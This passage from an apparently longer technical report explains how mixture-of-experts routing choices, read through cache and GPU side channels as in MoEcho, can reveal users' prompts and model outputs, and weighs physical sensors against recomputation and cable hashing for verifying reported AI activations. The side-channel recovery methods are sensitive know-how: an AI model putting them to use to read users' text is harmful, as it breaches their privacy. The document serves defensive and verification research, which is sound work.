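log₂ 35,960 = 15.1 bits

and the choices in all 24 layers carry at most 363 bits per token. The model uses some combinations much more often than others, which lowers the limit to an estimated 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits, so there is plenty of room for the choices to reveal it.

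Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small network to predict each token from the experts chosen for that token, and it was right 63.1% of the time. A larger network that used the choices for 32 tokens together was right 91.2% of the time. They trained the larger network on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on 10 million others from the same collection.

Nuriyev and Kulp got these results from a complete record. They ran the model themselves and recorded the expert choices in every layer. They did not test passages of hundreds of tokens or try the trained network on a different model. When they replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones to imitate measurement errors, accuracy fell, but the network still recovered some text.

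Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, obtained their records through side channels that software can read. Their spy program ran on the same machine as the model. On a CPU, it measured how the model used the processor's caches and memory. On a GPU, it read performance counters or timed its own access to a cache of memory addresses that it shared with the model.

The main target was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses 6 per layer for each token. While the model generates an answer, the spy program can track which experts it uses for each token in turn. From these sequences, Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's responses on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU.

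While the model processes a prompt, the spy program learns only how many tokens each expert receives:

Lᵢ = Σₜ Sᵢₜ

where Sᵢₜ is 1 if expert i processes token t and 0 if it does not. These totals still reveal a lot about a prompt with a known format. In short medical records that followed a template, Ding and colleagues identified the patient's illness 99.8% of the time, out of 116 possibilities. For short descriptions in free text, accuracy was 56.5%, even with the true totals instead of measured ones. For a model with only 4 experts per layer, it was 9.5%.

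The attack was also less accurate on a busy machine. The GPU method identified 94.3% of the active experts when no other workloads were running, but 68.3% with three competing workloads.

Neither study used a physical sensor. On a single GPU, a sensor might struggle to distinguish the experts because they all use the same tensor cores. Distinguishing them would be easier if a company placed different experts on different GPUs. As Nuriyev and Kulp point out, an observer might then only need to detect which GPUs were active. A current probe on each GPU might be enough to detect this.

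Batching would hide much of this signal. Suppose each of 32 GPUs holds one expert from every layer, and each token uses 4 at random. With a batch of n tokens, the expected fraction of busy GPUs is

1 − (28/32)ⁿ

For one token, 4 GPUs are busy. For 8 tokens, about 21 are, and for 64 tokens, nearly all of them are. With that many tokens, the observer could measure only how hard each GPU was working on text from many users combined. Models without experts run the same weights for every token, so this method would not work on them.

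### The cost of a software copy

Goodfire needed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for 3 billion tokens. After compression, they took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so activations from all of them would take up about 2 petabytes. The imagined array with a sensor over every 10-micrometre square of an H200 would produce that much data in a quarter of a second.

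Copying activations is also fast. The software first duplicates them within the GPU's memory so the model can keep running. A separate program then moves them to the computer's main memory, and another labels them and writes them to disk. A group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second this way, producing about 150 megabytes of activations per second. Ten such groups would finish the 3 billion tokens in six hours. A sensor array recording a single GPU would produce more than 800 times as much data per second, even with only one sensor per multiprocessor.

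Goodfire's engineers prepared the text in advance, so they did not have to capture live conversations. They ran it through the model as a prompt, which is much faster than having the model generate it. The owner of a model can do the same with an old conversation. Storing the text takes almost no space, because a token number fits in three bytes, and the owner can recompute the activations whenever someone wants to study them.

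In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the researcher Chris Olah lists other advantages of software, none of which a sensor array would offer. Recordings of artificial neurons contain no noise, and researchers can record exactly the same neurons again. They can also switch neurons off or change their values, which helps them separate causes from coincidences. Goodfire, for example, changed Kimi K2's reasoning while the model was running by strengthening or weakening patterns that its autoencoder had found.

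### Checking the software against the chip

The best remaining reason to use sensors is that the activations reported by the software might be false. An operator could run one model and report activations from another, or malware could alter the copy of the activations before it was saved to disk. A physical record might show that the reported activations don't match what the chip did.

Checking reported activations should be easier than discovering unknown ones. The inspector would use the reported activations, the weights and the schedule to predict the signal, then compare the prediction with the trace. This avoids the inverse problem and uses every moment of the run. In the earlier weight-recovery example, confirming a correlation of 0.001 took about 20 million traces. A coil sampled a billion times a second provides 20 million readings in 20 milliseconds, the time the example model takes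 to generate about six tokens. If the prediction had the same weak correlation with the signal, and the noise in each reading were independent, six tokens might be enough to confirm it.

That estimate is optimistic. Noise in neighbouring readings is often correlated, and the inspector would need a precise model of the GPU's emissions, with its predictions aligned to the trace to within about a nanosecond. More fundamentally, much of the agreement would come from the order of the operations, which would be the same for another model with the same architecture. The inspector would therefore have to rely on the small part of the signal that depends on the numbers being processed. That part may be hard to measure, since Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 used about the same energy to process random numbers as model-like ones. No published experiment appears to have tested reported activations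 in this way.

Simple sensors could catch cruder deceptions. A hidden addition to the prompt would make the first pass longer, and running a second model would take extra time and power. Baker and colleagues propose using compute accounting to look for such signs, but they do not rely on analog sensors to establish that a declaration is accurate. For that, they would add network taps that log traffic between chips.

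Recomputing a model's activations is a better way to check them than taking a physical record. A trusted computer with the weights and the text can calculate the activations that the declared model should have produced, apart from small rounding differences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists re-running chip activities and reading the operator's code among the ways to find out what chips are doing.

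The inspector also has to know that the operator has handed over the real text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a group of AI machines and the outside world. The taps calculate a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the data that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data, which must match the hash, and send it to a separate facility for checking.

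Together, these methods would cover what entered the data centre, what left it and what the declared model should have computed in between. The sensors would then only have to detect additional work, which doesn't require a map of the die. A current probe could help, although very different amounts of computation can produce the same power trace. A detailed sensor array would be useful mainly if an inspector needed proof of the numbers inside the chip and could not re-run the work.

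### Weights and users' text

A record that showed what a model was thinking would also expose what people had written to it. Nuriyev and Kulp advise companies to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself. The web text in their experiments included passwords and access keys. A record of activations would contain far more information than a record of expert choices.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in a fast section of GPU memory. In a demonstration, the researchers used the flaw to follow another user's chat with a language model. This was a software attack, but anyone who stole a sufficiently detailed sensor record could do something similar without access to the GPU.

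A sensor record could also expose the model's weights. Horvath and colleagues recovered small numbers of weights from repeated traces, and an array that ran continuously would collect far more data. A company might accept that risk in its own laboratory, where it already has the weights and the text. It would have much stronger reasons to refuse an outside inspector, especially one from a rival state. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend shielding GPUs and removing or securing nearby sensors, which would rule out an unprotected array over the die.

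An inspector can reduce the risk by keeping less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs only 30 numbers from each five-second trace. At four bytes each, they take up 120 bytes, far too few to hold the 1,500 tokens that the example model could generate in that time. If the sensor calculated the 30 numbers itself and deleted the trace, an inspector could still distinguish training from inference but couldn't read the conversations.

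More detailed checks would need more of the trace. The operator could keep it on site and give the inspector only a hash, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for network data. The inspector could later ask for an interval and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. If the trace was detailed enough to reveal activations, that interval would contain users' text, so the comparison would have to take place in a secure facility that released only the result.
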